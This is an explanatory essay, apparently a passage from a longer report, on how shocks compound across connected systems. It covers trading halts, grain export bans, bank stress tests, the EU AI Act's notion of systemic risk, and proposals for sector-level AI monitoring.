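During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second trading halt brought buyers back. Halts are less effective when investors have good reason to sell. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed below its level at the halt, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% for the day. Share prices began a lasting recovery only after the Federal Reserve promised huge support for lending on 23 March.

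A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close together that investors probably rushed to sell before the second one closed the market. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days.

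### Keeping grain moving

In a food crisis, the aim is usually to keep trade open. After food prices rose in 2007–2008 and 2010, the G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), whose members share figures on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. The members typically account for 80–90% of the world's production, consumption and trade in these crops. If prices jump, senior officials meet to discuss it. A government that knows other countries have plenty of grain has less reason to panic and ban exports.

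Rural 21's *AMIS* credits the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) with helping to keep trade restrictions relatively few and short during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but its author manages the system. Joseph Glauber and colleagues at the International Food Policy Research Institute estimated that restrictions in 2022 affected about 17% of the calories in world trade, close to the share in 2008, before AMIS existed. India banned most wheat exports in 2022 even though it takes part in AMIS.

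Preventing an export ban may also help more for some crops than for others. Estrades, Flores and Lezama (2026) found clear evidence in only a handful of sectors that export restrictions affect world prices. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) is probably still worth having, because sharing figures costs little compared with storing grain, but it hasn't been shown to stop a government that fears riots at home from banning exports.

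### Manual control and human authority

Operators can also stop a failure from spreading by disconnecting their computers and working by hand. In March 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay a ransom and switched many plants to manual operation, in some cases with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. The attack still cost it about £45 million. To keep this option, operators have to pay people to practise work that software normally does.

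Human authority over nuclear weapons serves a similar purpose, because it prevents a false alarm from automatically triggering a launch. But it slows decisions and relies on the judgment of the person in charge. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Requiring a second official to agree would protect against a deceived or panicking president, but it could delay a response to a real attack.

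### Recovering before the next shock

Faster repairs make it less likely that a second crisis will arrive before the first has ended. If shocks come at random, the chance that at least one arrives during repairs is

1 − e^(−rate of shocks × repair time).

If a country faces one shock every five years on average and needs two years to recover, it has a 33% chance of facing another shock before it has recovered. If recovery takes six months, the chance is about 10%. Faster recovery would therefore make crises less likely to compound, even if shocks were just as frequent.

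Utilities already speed up repairs by lending each other crews. Tens of thousands of workers from other American states and Canada helped restore power after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Lending works only when the lenders don't need the crews themselves. In a wider disaster, spare transformers would help more, but large ones cost millions of dollars each, and many fit only one type of site. Recovery also takes money, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks.

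### Who watches the links?

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor AI in one sector and share data about emerging risks, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole system. These bodies would look for gradual harms that add up. She combines this with central oversight of advanced AI to guard against a single very dangerous system. That oversight would include international monitoring, strict rules for developers and coordinated emergency responses.

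Parts of this network exist, mostly in finance. The European Systemic Risk Board studies how trouble spreads between banks, investment funds and countries, and its scientific advisers have reported on AI. In July 2026, the Bank of England launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings together financial firms, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The forum resembles one of Kasirzadeh's sector monitors, but no similar body connects banks with hospitals, farms and power companies.

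National risk registers cover more sectors but have tended to assess each danger separately. In July 2025, however, the British government published an analysis of 26 "chronic risks", slow pressures much like the Cascade Institute's stresses, and described links between them. The Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), an independent initiative hosted by the United Nations Foundation, wants other governments to do more of this. ASRA's *New STEER framework to help Governments upgrade National Risk Registers* introduces a tool that helps officials trace how one risk could lead to another and plan a response. Murray's *'Polycrisis world': Governments urged to appoint Systemic Risk Officers* reports that ASRA has also urged governments to appoint such officers.

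ASRA can advise governments but can't make a utility reveal its weaknesses or order a bank to hold more capital. Some of its advice is also too broad to act on. Its *Principles for systemic risk assessment and response* include compassion and the inherent value of non-human life, but an official can't tell from these when a warning is serious enough to require action. No international body both monitors all these sectors and has the power to make them prepare.

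### What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU has central oversight of advanced AI models, but its law uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense. The EU AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its harm to health, safety, rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the companies and people who use the model. The Act's *Recital 111* explains that such risks result from "particularly high capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the European Commission can designate models below that threshold.

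Systemic risk, as the term is used for banks and power grids, comes from how the parts of a system are connected. For example, hundreds of funds using small trading models, each well below the threshold, could all sell on the same day. The Act's rules on systemic risk would probably miss that danger. They would cover a powerful model that helped a terrorist make a weapon, even if the attack never spread from one system to another. The Act's narrower definition gives regulators specific companies to supervise, but a developer can comply with these rules while the systems around its model become more fragile.

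### Stress tests

In a bank stress test, a regulator calculates whether each bank has enough capital to cover its losses in an imaginary crisis, so it can see which banks need more capital before a real crisis. The Bank of England's 2025 test assumed a severe recession, and the banks passed. When the Hormuz crisis began, the Bank could compare it with that scenario and judge that energy prices and markets had not yet moved as far (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

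A system-wide stress test also covers how banks, funds and insurers would react to one another. In Britain's current test, a geopolitical and supply shock causes a deep recession and AI companies also lose value, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). This comes unusually close to testing how shocks compound, but to measure that effect, the Bank of England would also have to run each shock separately and compare the losses.

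Other exercises deal with technology failures. In October 2026 British financial firms and authorities rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, and in 2027 the Bank will test how they would handle disruption caused by advanced AI. Breeden also describes work with other countries to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they would all sell together. The simulations might show how to give the agents goals that make such herding less likely.

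A Bank of England exercise published in 2022 tested how climate change, without an AI crash, would affect banks and insurers. Climate risks reduced their average yearly profits by around 10–15%, which is serious but not enough to make them fail.

Stress tests can also create false confidence. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay near zero, but Silicon Valley Bank failed the next year because rates had risen. The bank wasn't in the test, but that scenario would not have exposed its weakness. Stress tests may even make banks more alike if they all prepare for the same imaginary crisis by buying the same "safe" assets.

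### When protection does harm

Cutting connections can also block aid. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, many airlines stopped flying to the affected countries, which made it harder for aid workers and supplies to reach them. Exemptions can reduce this harm. In June 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. The agreement protects emergency supplies but not the much larger amounts of food that poor countries buy for themselves.

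Slowing AI development has a similar drawback, since it could delay better flood warnings and software repairs. How much it delays them depends on which AI is slowed. Weather forecasting doesn't need a general-purpose model that can break into a company's network, so limits on the most capable general models would preserve most of AI's benefits for forecasting. Defenders looking for security flaws do need such models, so the limits would hinder them more. Letting defenders use these models before the public does would help, as long as they could fix the flaws before criminals obtained similar tools.

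Central control could become a single point of failure. An office that collected reports of weaknesses from every bank, hospital and power company would be an obvious target for hackers. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its central personnel agency. A central AI regulator might also make a bad decision that affected every country at once, or serve the interests of whoever controlled it.

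Kasirzadeh's sector monitors would reduce this danger if each could act on its own when the centre failed. They could also keep the details of their weaknesses private and share only warnings, for example that most hospitals in a region depend on one supplier. But separate bodies take longer to agree, and a hospital regulator may not realise that a fault it considers minor could stop a nearby power company.
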